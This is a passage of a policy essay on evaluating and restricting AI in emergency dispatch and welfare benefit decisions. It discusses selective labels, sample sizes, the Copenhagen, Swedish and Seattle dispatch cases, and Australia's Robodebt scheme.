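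Reviewers should not see the AI's output or the original decision, since either could sway them. They should also decide before learning the outcome, because a call sounds more alarming to someone who knows the patient died. In a benefit office, the second official needs the claimant's original papers, not the AI's summary.

Experts cannot recover facts missing from the case file, and they often disagree. An agency can have two experts judge each case separately, then publish how often they differed. If they disagree on 10% of cases, their verdicts cannot show that the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in 2,000.

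### Appeals

Benefit agencies already have one measure of error, the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 180 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 1.8%, if the 9,800 refusals nobody appealed were all right, to 99.8%, if they were all wrong.

A random sample narrows this range. If officials re-decide 400 of the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed and find 40 wrong, about 980 of the 9,800 are probably wrong. Adding the 180 successful appeals gives an error rate of roughly 11.6%.

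A successful appeal does not always show that the first decision was a mistake, because the claimant may have brought new evidence. The office should therefore record the reason for each reversal. A sudden rise in reversals after a software update is still a useful warning, and it is easy to monitor. Appeals do not uncover mistaken approvals, because claimants have no reason to contest them.

### Staggered rollout

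Unlike the methods above, a staggered rollout uses the AI in real decisions. Offices start using it on different dates, preferably in random order. Analysts compare each office with its own past and with offices that are still waiting, which helps them separate the AI's effect from changes that affect every office, such as a flu season.

Researchers in Australia introduced telephone triage for residents of aged care homes in 11 steps between 2013 and 2016. *Virtual Care Initiatives for Older Adults in Australia* reports that hospital admissions fell from 12% to 10% and emergency visits within seven days from 5.7% to 4.9%. The order of the steps was not random, so homes that started early may have differed from those that started late.

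A staggered rollout can show whether a tool shortens waits or changes how staff behave, which replays and silent runs cannot. But it exposes real people to the AI's mistakes and is too small to detect very rare ones. An agency should therefore use it last, after other evidence suggests the step is safe.

### The outcomes nobody records

A service that refers a caller to a nurse often never learns whether the caller was in danger. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether he would have returned for trial, so the court's records show this outcome only for defendants whom judges released.

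*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses Y* for the true outcome and Z for whether somebody observed it (1 if so, 0 if not). The recorded outcome is Y = Z × Y*. In dispatch, Y* can be defined as 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise. If a caller had a heart attack at home and nobody followed up, the recorded outcome is 0, the same as for a caller with a sprained ankle. An analyst who treats unobserved outcomes as "no emergency" will therefore mistake the riskiest downgrades for safe ones.

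Statistical corrections can fill such gaps only under strong assumptions. One is that, among callers with similar records, the chance of follow-up is unrelated to the true outcome. Another is that every kind of caller has some chance of being followed up. Both tend to fail in dispatch because a nurse may hear breathlessness that she does not write down, and some complaints never lead to an ambulance. Without the first assumption, the data can usually give only a range for the error rate.

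*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling part of the gap with cases that experts consistently decide the same way. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it is circular as evidence for lifting an exclusion, because it assumes that nurses are right whenever they agree.

The missing outcomes can also distort fraud detection. An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it, so a model trained on past investigations partly reflects whom investigators used to suspect. Investigating a small random sample of claims would provide a fairer baseline, but it would intrude on people who have done nothing to prompt it.

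#### Finding out what happened

An agency can recover missing outcomes in several ways:

| Remedy | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone a random sample of diverted callers | Harm that never led to a hospital visit | Staff time, and some people do not answer |
| Link calls to hospital and death records | Deaths and admissions among nearly everyone traced | Legal permission, reliable identity data and delay |
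| Send a crew to a random sample of callers the service would normally divert | The patient's condition at the time | Ambulance time that someone else may need |
| Re-decide a random sample of refused claims | Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | Officials' time and contact with claimants |

In *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) linked 12,653 calls about suspected COVID-19 in northern England to national health records. Call handlers sent no ambulance to 2,000 of the callers, and 70 of them (3.5%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. The call centre's own data would not have shown these outcomes. But only about a third of the 70 deteriorated within 72 hours, and the records cannot show whether an ambulance on the first day would have helped the others.

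In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) used a much narrower definition of a miss. They traced 94,488 Danish callers whom staff had assessed as less than highly urgent and asked three outside specialists to review the 152 deaths that occurred on the day of the call. The panel judged none definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable, one for every 5,249 callers. This count leaves out the many people who would survive a missed emergency with lasting damage. It is also weak evidence about callers who get no ambulance, because only one of the 152 who died was such a caller.

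The English and Danish figures differ more than 180-fold, largely because the researchers counted different things in different populations. An agency has to define a miss before it looks at the data, so that it can't choose the definition that favors its tool.

Linking records also leaves people out. Of the 314,134 calls in the Danish study, only 191,524 had both a valid identity number and a triage code. The missing calls may not be typical, since a passer-by who finds a stranger unconscious is unlikely to know the stranger's number. Callers who hang up are also easy to miss. They made up about 10% of first calls in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, a study of England's non-emergency health line. When they later went to an emergency department, 80% of the visits were unavoidable, not far below the 84.6% for callers who stayed on the line. If an automated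 voice made more people hang up, the AI's measured accuracy could stay the same while more sick people went without help.

Telephone follow-up can reach most people. *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care* describes an American study that traced 431 of 443 patients whom crews had not taken to hospital. But the 12 untraced patients were 2.7% of the total, over 50 times a miss threshold of 0.05%, so an agency that wants to verify so low a rate must check hospital and death records for everyone it cannot reach. At 15 minutes each, 6,000 calls would also take 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person.

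### How many cases are enough

Suppose a board allows at most one downgrade in 2,000, or 0.05%, to involve a true emergency. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.05% and n at 6,000, that chance is about 5%, so an agency that finds no misses in 6,000 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%.

The general formula is called the rule of three: after n cases without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. With one miss, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The table shows how long a service with ten suitable cases a day would need to confirm a rate below 0.05%, first for all callers and then for a group that makes up 5% of them:

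| Misses found | Cases needed | Days for all callers | Days for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 600 | 12,000 (33 years) |
| 1 | 9,500 | 950 | 19,000 (52 years) |
| 2 | 12,600 | 1,260 | 25,200 (69 years) |

Waiting 33 years is impractical for a single service, and the average may not apply to everyone. Ten services that pooled their cases would need 60 days to collect enough for all callers and a little over three years for the group. The Danish study covered regions with 75% of the country's population for 18 months, but a group of that size would have included only about 4,700 of its callers.

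A good tool can fail the test by bad luck. An AI that missed one emergency in 5,249 cases, the rate of potentially preventable deaths in Denmark, would comfortably meet the threshold but have only a 32% chance of getting through 6,000 cases without a miss. An agency that expects a few misses should plan for a larger sample from the start. If it extends a 6,000-case test to 9,500 cases after seeing a miss, a tool exactly at the threshold would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

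The calculation also assumes that the agency detects every miss. If follow-up finds only half of them, the agency needs twice as many cases. The result applies only to the version of the software that the agency tested. If the vendor replaces the model after 500 days, the agency must, strictly speaking, start counting cases again from zero, although it can replay the earlier calls to see whether the new version would have treated any of them differently.

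Looser thresholds need far less data. An agency can confirm a miss rate below 1% with 300 cases and no misses, which takes 30 days at ten cases a day. For the group that makes up 5% of cases, it takes 600 days. The Belgian audit of 180 calls could have ruled out only rates above about 1.7%, even if the reviewers had found no errors.

### Who should have to prove what

One side in this dispute would keep AI out of a step until evidence of this kind exists. The review of dispatch research is close to this position, since it calls for prospective and real-world studies before services adopt AI routinely. The other side replies that excluding AI also harms people, because call centres are short of staff, callers wait in queues, and call-takers make mistakes.

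The evidence on human mistakes is strong. Dutch call handlers skipped most of the obligatory questions, and in 13 of the 18 potentially preventable Danish deaths, the call handler had not used the protocol or had used it incorrectly. The threshold applies to staff too, so an agency should use the same follow-up for callers whom staff divert.

But a high human error rate does not show that the AI's is lower. The Singapore model had the same information as the call-takers and still undertriaged more people. A model that gives too little weight to jaw pain will also do so on every shift in every centre that buys it, whereas a nurse who tends to dismiss it may have colleagues who don't. The Dutch findings support using software to remind staff which questions to ask more than they support using it to interpret the answers.

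Staff shortages are a reason to let AI collect a caller's address and symptoms while she keeps her place in the queue, but not to let it send her away. If nobody is free to answer, the alternative to the AI is an unanswered phone, so collecting those details could do a lot of good.

The agency can use the values the board has already set to estimate the benefit it loses by waiting for evidence. Let B again be the benefit of freeing an ambulance and L the loss from a missed emergency. While the agency collects 6,000 cases that the AI would have downgraded, it forgoes at most 6,000 × B. If a missed emergency is 2,000 times as bad as a freed ambulance is good, this limit equals 3 × L, the harm of three missed emergencies. The limit is the same for any ratio, because a higher ratio requires proportionally more cases but makes each freed ambulance worth proportionally less compared with a missed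 emergency.

Using the AI immediately could do far more harm than waiting. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would miss 60 emergencies in those 6,000 calls. If the rate were 0.02%, it would miss about one, and waiting would have caused the agency some loss. Since nobody knows the rate beforehand, accepting a limited loss from waiting seems better than risking the much larger one.

This defence of exclusion holds only if the agency is collecting the evidence. If no one runs the AI silently or checks what happened to callers, the harm from waiting grows every year and the exclusion becomes permanent through neglect. If a small group has too few cases to provide that evidence, the agency should exclude AI from the step only for that group.

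### What would open a closed step

For a high-risk step such as referring callers away from an ambulance, an agency could reasonably ask for all of the following:

1. In a replay on the agency's own past calls, the AI misses no more emergencies than staff did, overall or in any group large enough to measure.
2. In a silent run of a frozen version, the upper bound on the miss rate is below the board's threshold. The agency has fixed the definition of a miss, the sample size and the permitted number of misses in advance.
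3. The agency has traced nearly everyone the AI would have downgraded, including callers whom staff also diverted, so that missing outcomes could not reverse the result.
4. In paired simulated calls, the AI's answer changes when a dangerous detail appears, including details too rare for the silent run to contain.

If the AI passes, the agency can let it handle the step in a few places at a time and continue the follow-up. If the AI passes for most callers but there are too few cases from a particular group, such as people who speak through an interpreter, the agency would not use it for that group.

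Benefit decisions often need much less. An office might require that no more than 20% of the claimants a fraud tool flags are entitled to their money. To test this, it can run the tool silently, keep paying everyone and have officials investigate 200 flagged claimants chosen at random. If no more than 30 turn out to be entitled, the 95% upper bound on the share of flagged claimants who are entitled is below 20%. At four cases a day, the investigations would take 50 working days.

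## Setting the exclusions for emergency dispatch

No published study of AI in dispatch provides anything close to the evidence needed to justify letting software refer callers away from an ambulance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review from September 2026, covers 18 studies published since January 2021. In 11 of them, researchers built a model from past records and tested it on similar records. Three used simulated calls or written scenarios, two looked back at software already in use, and two were randomised trials. The trials showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

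The reviewers rated all 11 model-building studies at high risk of bias. None tested its model on independent data from elsewhere, and none checked calibration, or whether predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a model is calibrated, about one in 100 callers given a 1% risk has the emergency. An agency can't use a model to keep missed emergencies below a set threshold if the model's percentages may be wrong. Results also varied widely. One model far outperformed existing practice at identifying traffic crashes that needed lights and sirens, while another reached 75.0% accuracy, slightly below the dispatchers' 76.8%.

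Much of this research is dated. Twelve of the 18 studies appeared before 2024, and the reviewers left out conference papers and preprints, where AI researchers often publish first. Current software is probably more accurate, but an accurate system tested in Copenhagen made little difference to what dispatchers did.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listens to emergency calls and estimates every second how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. The software could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen when the probability rose above a set level. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who accepted it had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

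The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the software suspected an arrest, chance decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls this way, then removed those in which a national register showed no arrest, and some others, such as calls where someone had already started CPR. That left 654 calls:

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
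|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the software detected arrests better than the dispatchers it advised. Across all the calls it processed, it flagged 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. When dispatchers saw alerts, the software was faster than them by about 20 seconds on average, and they still missed 22 arrests that it had flagged.

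False alarms probably explain much of this. More than 80% of alerts were for patients who had not had an arrest, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. The researchers estimated that acting on every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more full responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Many services would accept that increase, because an alert of this kind can only get a caller more help, and a missed arrest is usually fatal.

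The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less alert to the 15% that the software missed. The review cites a later study of such software's errors, in which misses were common when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Those calls are hard for dispatchers too, and the lack of an alert could falsely reassure them. The software was also unavailable for a quarter of calls during the trial, so dispatchers had to be able to work without it.

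### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Swedish dispatchers relied on their software much more. In the MADLAD trial, which ran from February 2021 to December 2024, Spangler and colleagues gave dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland a tool to use when an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. The tool then randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or kept the scores hidden. In both cases, before choosing which patient to send the ambulance to, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

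The tool was a statistical model with 2,367 inputs, mostly recorded answers and words from the call notes. It predicted outcomes such as whether the crew would find something abnormal or take the patient to hospital with lights and sirens. The researchers judged both the tool and the dispatchers by the National Early Warning Score, which measures how ill a patient is from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The tool did not predict this score directly, but the researchers had weighted its predictions to produce a combined risk score that behaved much like the National Early Warning Score, so the comparison may favour the tool.

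In 1,245 situations, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Picking at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), where 1 means no difference. The tool led to one better choice in about 17 situations.

That result is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs statistically, and they report that changing the random seed for that step can change whether the result is statistically significant. Dispatchers also seem to have repeated some comparisons when they were randomly assigned not to see the tool's advice. Of the 350 comparisons excluded because dispatchers ran another before sending an ambulance, 200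 had started in the group without advice. The review rates the trial at high risk of bias. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but a second trial could easily fail to find it.

#### How often dispatchers followed the tool

Dispatchers chose the tool's top patient 80.9% of the time when they could see its advice and 54.0% of the time when they couldn't, so the tool seems to have changed about one decision in four.

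The tool marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was lower. Always following it would have been right in 78.5% of the high-confidence cases and 67.4% of the others. Dispatchers followed it at almost the same rate in both, 81.7% and 80.3%. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance also fell, from 202 seconds to 96. That helps the patient at the front of the queue, but it could mean that dispatchers and nurses discussed the choice less.

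A centre could deal with this by hiding the tool's less confident advice. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers decided alone in the cases where advice was hidden and followed the tool in the rest, they would be right 71.8% of the time, only slightly less than the 72.2% they would reach by always following it.

Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed cardiac arrests that accurate software had flagged, while dispatchers in Sweden followed weak advice about as readily as strong advice. This may be because the Danish alerts interrupted calls and were usually false, whereas the Swedish dispatchers asked for advice and got it on the same screen. Whatever the reason, a centre cannot know how much a human check will filter out until it measures this with its own staff.

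### The limits the Swedish researchers set in advance

Spangler and colleagues restricted their tool before the trial began, and their restrictions are the closest thing in dispatch to the label on a medical device:

| Limit | How the researchers enforced it |
|---|---|
| Only adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens | The software did not let dispatchers select anyone else |
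| No referral away from an ambulance | The nurse had already decided that each patient needed one |
| No cases in which location should decide | Dispatchers left them out |
| No cases in which the scene changed the risk, such as a patient outdoors in the cold or one with medical staff beside her | Dispatchers left them out |
| No calls that arrived more than 30 minutes apart | Dispatchers left them out |
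| No changes to the model except retraining on newer data | The researchers froze it and retrained it twice |

The limits on location and the scene work like contraindications. The tool estimated how ill each patient was, which is of little use in choosing between two patients if one is freezing or the ambulance is next door to the other. The researchers wrote the rule without waiting for a patient to freeze, although the FDA's standard for a contraindication would have required them to wait.

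The safest limits in the table are those the software enforced, because a hurried dispatcher could not override them by mistake. These regions also usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so ranking the low-priority patients rarely affected anyone in immediate danger. The same tool would be riskier in a city that often runs out of ambulances.

The researchers' trial excluded higher-risk patients and people who may not need an ambulance, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown the tool works for either group. They also suggest that others could safely try tools of similar accuracy on higher-risk patients, but their data don't support this.

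### Prompts to divert callers in Seattle

Seattle's fire department uses AI for a decision that the Swedish researchers kept out of their trial. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has monitored the city's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas rather than send an ambulance right away. Beekman (2026) revealed this in June in the Seattle Times article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Danish researchers had studied Corti's software as a way to detect cardiac arrest, where a false alert sends an ambulance unnecessarily. A false prompt in Seattle delays help for the caller.

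American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, has run the nurse line since February 2022, before the prompts began. At that time, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The department reported that transfers rose by 32% after the prompts began, although a Corti news release had put the rise at 50%. Dispatchers made about 8,000 transfers in 2025. If the 32% rise applies to that total, about 1,900 of those callers would otherwise have stayed in the ordinary system. The department had no comparison group, so the prompts may not have caused the whole increase.

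#### What the city doesn't know

The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers. It also doesn't know how long many of them wait, because in 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its time standards and stopped tracking them. Beekman reported in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny* that more than 4,600 trips fell under this exemption in 2025. A board that accepted one missed emergency in 2,000 diversions would tolerate about four a year in Seattle, but the city can't tell whether the real number is four or 80.

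From the limited information available, the benefit is smaller than the word "diverted" implies. In 2024 the nurses sent 59% of the callers they assessed to an emergency room by ambulance and another 14% by ride-share car, so for most callers the transfer only delayed an ambulance trip. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, blames a shortage of other places that can see the patient. A delay can still help if a crew reaches someone in greater danger first, but the city would need the missing waiting times to know how often that happens.

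#### A death before the prompts began

In April 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 because knee pain had left her unable to get out of bed. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, which ordered an ambulance. Over the next four hours she called back four times, once mentioning congestive heart failure, but nobody reassessed her. An ambulance reached her building after more than ten hours and left without her. She was later found dead. The cause and timing of her death are disputed, and phone records suggest she was still alive two days after her first call. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that AMR settled her estate's lawsuit this summer.

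The live prompts started 20 months after Hogan's call, so they played no part in her death. But OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the software to a wrongful death suit. Her case is evidence about the nurse line and the people running it. It shows what can go wrong when nobody is responsible for reassessing a caller after a downgrade, and software that downgrades more callers does not solve that problem.

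#### The defence

The department describes its approach as conservative. Its assistant chief, Chris Lombard, told Beekman that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti makes the same point and adds that its role is to support dispatchers' clinical judgement, not replace it. The policy also responds to a shortage. In KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, says the number of calls is growing fast while the number of vehicles is fixed.

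Dispatchers' freedom to ignore the prompts matters, but the prompts can still affect their decisions. The department's own medical director credited the prompts with the rise in transfers. Swedish dispatchers were equally free to ignore their tool and followed it four times out of five. Seattle has not published how often its dispatchers follow the prompts, though the software could easily record this.

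Sayre, who also co-authored the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but in 2025 he said they had not. He nevertheless told the same symposium that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to "turn it on for higher-acuity calls". Without outcome data, the department seems to have validated only that the software can run during a call and change what dispatchers do. The department could have tested the system better with the Copenhagen design, by having the software hide prompts at random.

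#### The 2019 warning and the council's questions

In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government had already warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), but little seems to have come of them. Her memo listed accents, disabilities and race among the sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The Seattle computational linguist Emily Bender makes a similar objection in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Speech software works better for some people than for others, so she thinks a service must test it on every variety of language its callers speak. Studies of cardiac arrest software give her objection some support, because they link some missed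 cases to language barriers.

In September 2026 the city council's public safety committee questioned the department. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for those waits. Scoggins told Beekman that AMR would have to agree to any change before its current contract ends. Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but did not immediately give details. Council member Rob Saka was glad that humans remained in the loop. The committee reasonably focused more on the waits than on the prompts, because nobody can judge the prompts without knowing what happens to the callers.

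EMS1 reported that experts called on the city in November to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation, so the prompts were evidently still in use then. The City of Seattle's *AI & Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a product called Corti Assistant. The assessment may concern note-taking rather than the live prompts, because the department was also planning to use AI to take notes for crews.

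### Language models as dispatchers

Two of the studies in the review, both published since the start of 2025, tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one, researchers gave GPT-4o Mini written scenarios and asked it to pick the most urgent ambulance request. It agreed with a panel of paramedics in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of cases where the panel was unanimous. Most of its disagreements were therefore in cases that also divided the paramedics, but it still differed from a unanimous panel in about one case in 16.

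GPT-4o Mini is a small model from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what a language model could do now. But a higher score on the same test would not show that a model is right about patients, because the test measures agreement with paramedics about written scenarios. A scenario already contains whatever its author considered relevant, while callers leave things out.

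In the other study, *DispatchMAS*, physicians judged that the AI dispatcher contacted the right outside service in 94% of the simulated calls, told the caller when to ring back in 97% and gave appropriate advice in 91%. The review gives no matching figures for human dispatchers, so it is unclear whether 91% is good. That rate would be decent for a training exercise, but on a live line with 100 medical calls a day, about nine callers a day would not get appropriate advice.

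Language models also have problems that the Swedish tool didn't. The reviewers mention invented statements and slow responses, and a model that holds a conversation chooses the questions as well as interpreting the answers. No test so far has covered a model that could end a call or refuse an ambulance, so the case for letting a language model do either is weaker than it is for the Swedish tool, even though language models are more capable in general.

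### Steps to exclude

Researchers have not tested AI at all on most of the steps that should stay closed to it, so they have not shown that it does harm there. But a mistake in one of these steps could kill someone without anybody finding out.

| Step closed to AI | Main reason | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Referring a caller away from an ambulance, or prompting a dispatcher to do so | No crew sees the patient, so a mistake may stay hidden | None on safety: no trial and no published outcomes from Seattle |
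| Lowering a priority that a person has set | The delay may be irreversible | Weak: in a replay in Singapore, a model undertriaged more patients than staff did |
| Ending, merging or discarding an emergency call | The caller may be reporting a different patient or new symptoms | None either way |
| Marking a call as probably not an emergency | Staff may stop looking for one | Moderate that software misses emergencies; none on how staff react |
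| Ranking patients across priority levels, or choosing between urgent ones | The last free ambulance may go to the wrong person | None: the Swedish trial left these cases out |
| Choosing between patients when distance or the scene matters | A risk score does not capture either | None: the limit rests on the Swedish researchers' reasoning |

The exclusion on merging calls would rule out New Orleans's screening of duplicate crash reports unless the city wrote an explicit exception.

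Excluding AI from referrals would mean more ambulance trips, and Seattle's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many. Suppose the prompts add 1,900 diversions a year and these callers resemble the others on the nurse line, of whom 59% end up in an ambulance anyway. Switching off the prompts would then add about 780 ambulance trips a year, or roughly two a day. This would increase AMR's roughly 50,000 annual responses in Seattle by less than 2%. The other 1,100 callers would get their ambulances sooner, which could strain the service at busy times. Still, the added load seems small enough to accept in order to keep untested software out of the decision.

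Seattle could do this without removing the software, by switching it to a silent run and tracing every caller it would have diverted. If the software flagged about as many people as dispatchers now transfer, the city would need about nine months to collect the 6,000 cases required to test a limit of one in 2,000.

Dispatchers could still refer callers to nurses in the meantime, with the same follow-up. Anyone who calls back should get a new assessment from a person.

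### Steps to permit with conditions

The steps below mostly add help or information. They can still cause harm by using up ambulances or distracting staff, so each needs its own limits.

| Step | Conditions | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest | The software never shows an all-clear, staff follow the protocol on every call, and the agency caps false alerts | Moderate that the software detects more arrests; one trial found no significant benefit |
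| Ranking low-priority patients who are waiting for an ambulance | A nurse has confirmed that each needs one, the tool hides less confident advice, and the agency caps how often anyone can be overtaken | Weak to moderate: one trial with a small, fragile benefit |
| Transcribing or translating a live call | The call-taker still listens, and nobody downgrades a caller on the basis of the text alone | Weak: error rates from a few research systems |
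| Reminding call-takers of questions they have skipped | The tool does not interpret the answers or suggest a priority | Indirect: staff often skip questions, but no trial has tested the reminder |
| Flagging people who call back | The flag leads only to a new assessment by a person | None: Hogan's case shows the need, not that a flag would work |
| Adding a drone with a defibrillator to the response | The ambulance goes regardless | Weak: one model tested on past data |
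| Collecting details when no call-taker is free | The caller keeps her place, and the software cannot end the call | None on patient outcomes |

The condition on false alerts for cardiac arrest needs a numerical limit. In Copenhagen, more than four in five alerts were false. The extra load on ambulances was tolerable, but dispatchers may have learned to ignore the software. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more arrests. An agency could choose the threshold by running the software without showing dispatchers its alerts. It could then show the alerts to a randomly chosen half of dispatchers to test whether they recognise more arrests or are only distracted.

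Transcription warrants more caution than people usually give a clerical tool. In one study cited in the review, the best speech system still got 42% of words wrong. On simulated French emergency calls, a system trained on similar calls had an error rate of 16%, compared with 36% for Whisper, a general-purpose system from OpenAI. Newer systems are probably better, but their average error rate is a poor guide to how well they transcribe callers who have strong accents or are struggling to breathe. An agency should measure errors separately for those groups and treat a missing "not" as more serious than a misspelt street name.

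Deciding whether to send a drone with a defibrillator is a step where a wrong prediction does limited harm. Researchers built a model that predicts how long an ambulance will take, so that a dispatch centre can send a drone when the drone would arrive sooner. They estimated that the model could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer flights. If the prediction is wrong, the patient may wait longer for a defibrillator, but the ambulance is still on its way.

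### Steps to permit

An agency can permit AI with fewer safeguards when its output arrives after the emergency response or when a person can quickly correct it. Reviewing completed calls is the clearest case. Seattle's staff can check only a small share of calls, while the software can check many more for skipped questions. Lombard told Beekman that the department used the software only for these reviews until the live prompts began. Boston's ambulance service uses Corti's software in a similar way. There is little evidence that such reviews improve care, but a wrong result cannot delay an ambulance. Supervisors should listen to the recording before they discipline anyone based on a review.

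Software can also draft the crew's notes if the crew checks them before another clinician relies on them. It can suggest a route once a dispatcher has assigned the ambulance, since the driver can see a closed road and ignore the suggestion. The only study of routing in the review reports 92.3% accuracy without clearly defining what counted as accurate, so the reason to permit route suggestions is the driver's control, not the study.

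Permission to use AI should apply to a particular step in dispatch, not to a whole product. Seattle started with software that reviewed finished calls. Later, the same company's AI was prompting dispatchers to divert callers, and by then no public body had considered whether approving this use was a separate decision.

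## Setting the exclusions for benefit decisions

Benefit agencies have automated decisions for longer than dispatch centres have, and some of their systems did so much damage that courts and official inquiries later worked out what had gone wrong. An agency can therefore base several exclusions on harm that has already happened. But this record mostly covers disasters, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that welfare offices use.

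### Averaged incomes in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings, and demanded money back from them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's income for the tax year from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared this average with what she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked her to show that her report was right, and billed her if she didn't.

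Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in one half of the year and claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she correctly reported zero. An expert who advised the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes on paper, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

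The software therefore influenced both whom the agency pursued and what it accepted as evidence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Justice Beach (2026) approved a new settlement of the class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* after a Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The New Daily (2026) reports that the settlement is worth A$548.5 million and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it wrongly claimed.

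Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, and by the end of 2016 critics were attacking it publicly. Tribunals rejected averaging in many appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency paused Robodebt in January 2017, then resumed it after the Ombudsman found that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

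A suitable exclusion would bar the agency from treating a software estimate or a claimant's silence as evidence of an overpayment. An official would then need payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question before raising a debt. This rule would have stopped Robodebt if the agency had obeyed it. The agency might not have, because it was already breaking a law that required it to assess income fortnight by fortnight.

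Robodebt was also supposed to exclude some vulnerable people, identified by markers on their files. But staff applied the markers inconsistently and many lapsed, so people who should have been excluded got debt letters. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency document who is excluded from a compliance process and write the exclusion mechanism into the software's technical specifications. It also called for an end to the automatic expiry of these markers.

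### Fraud findings in Michigan and care hours in Arkansas

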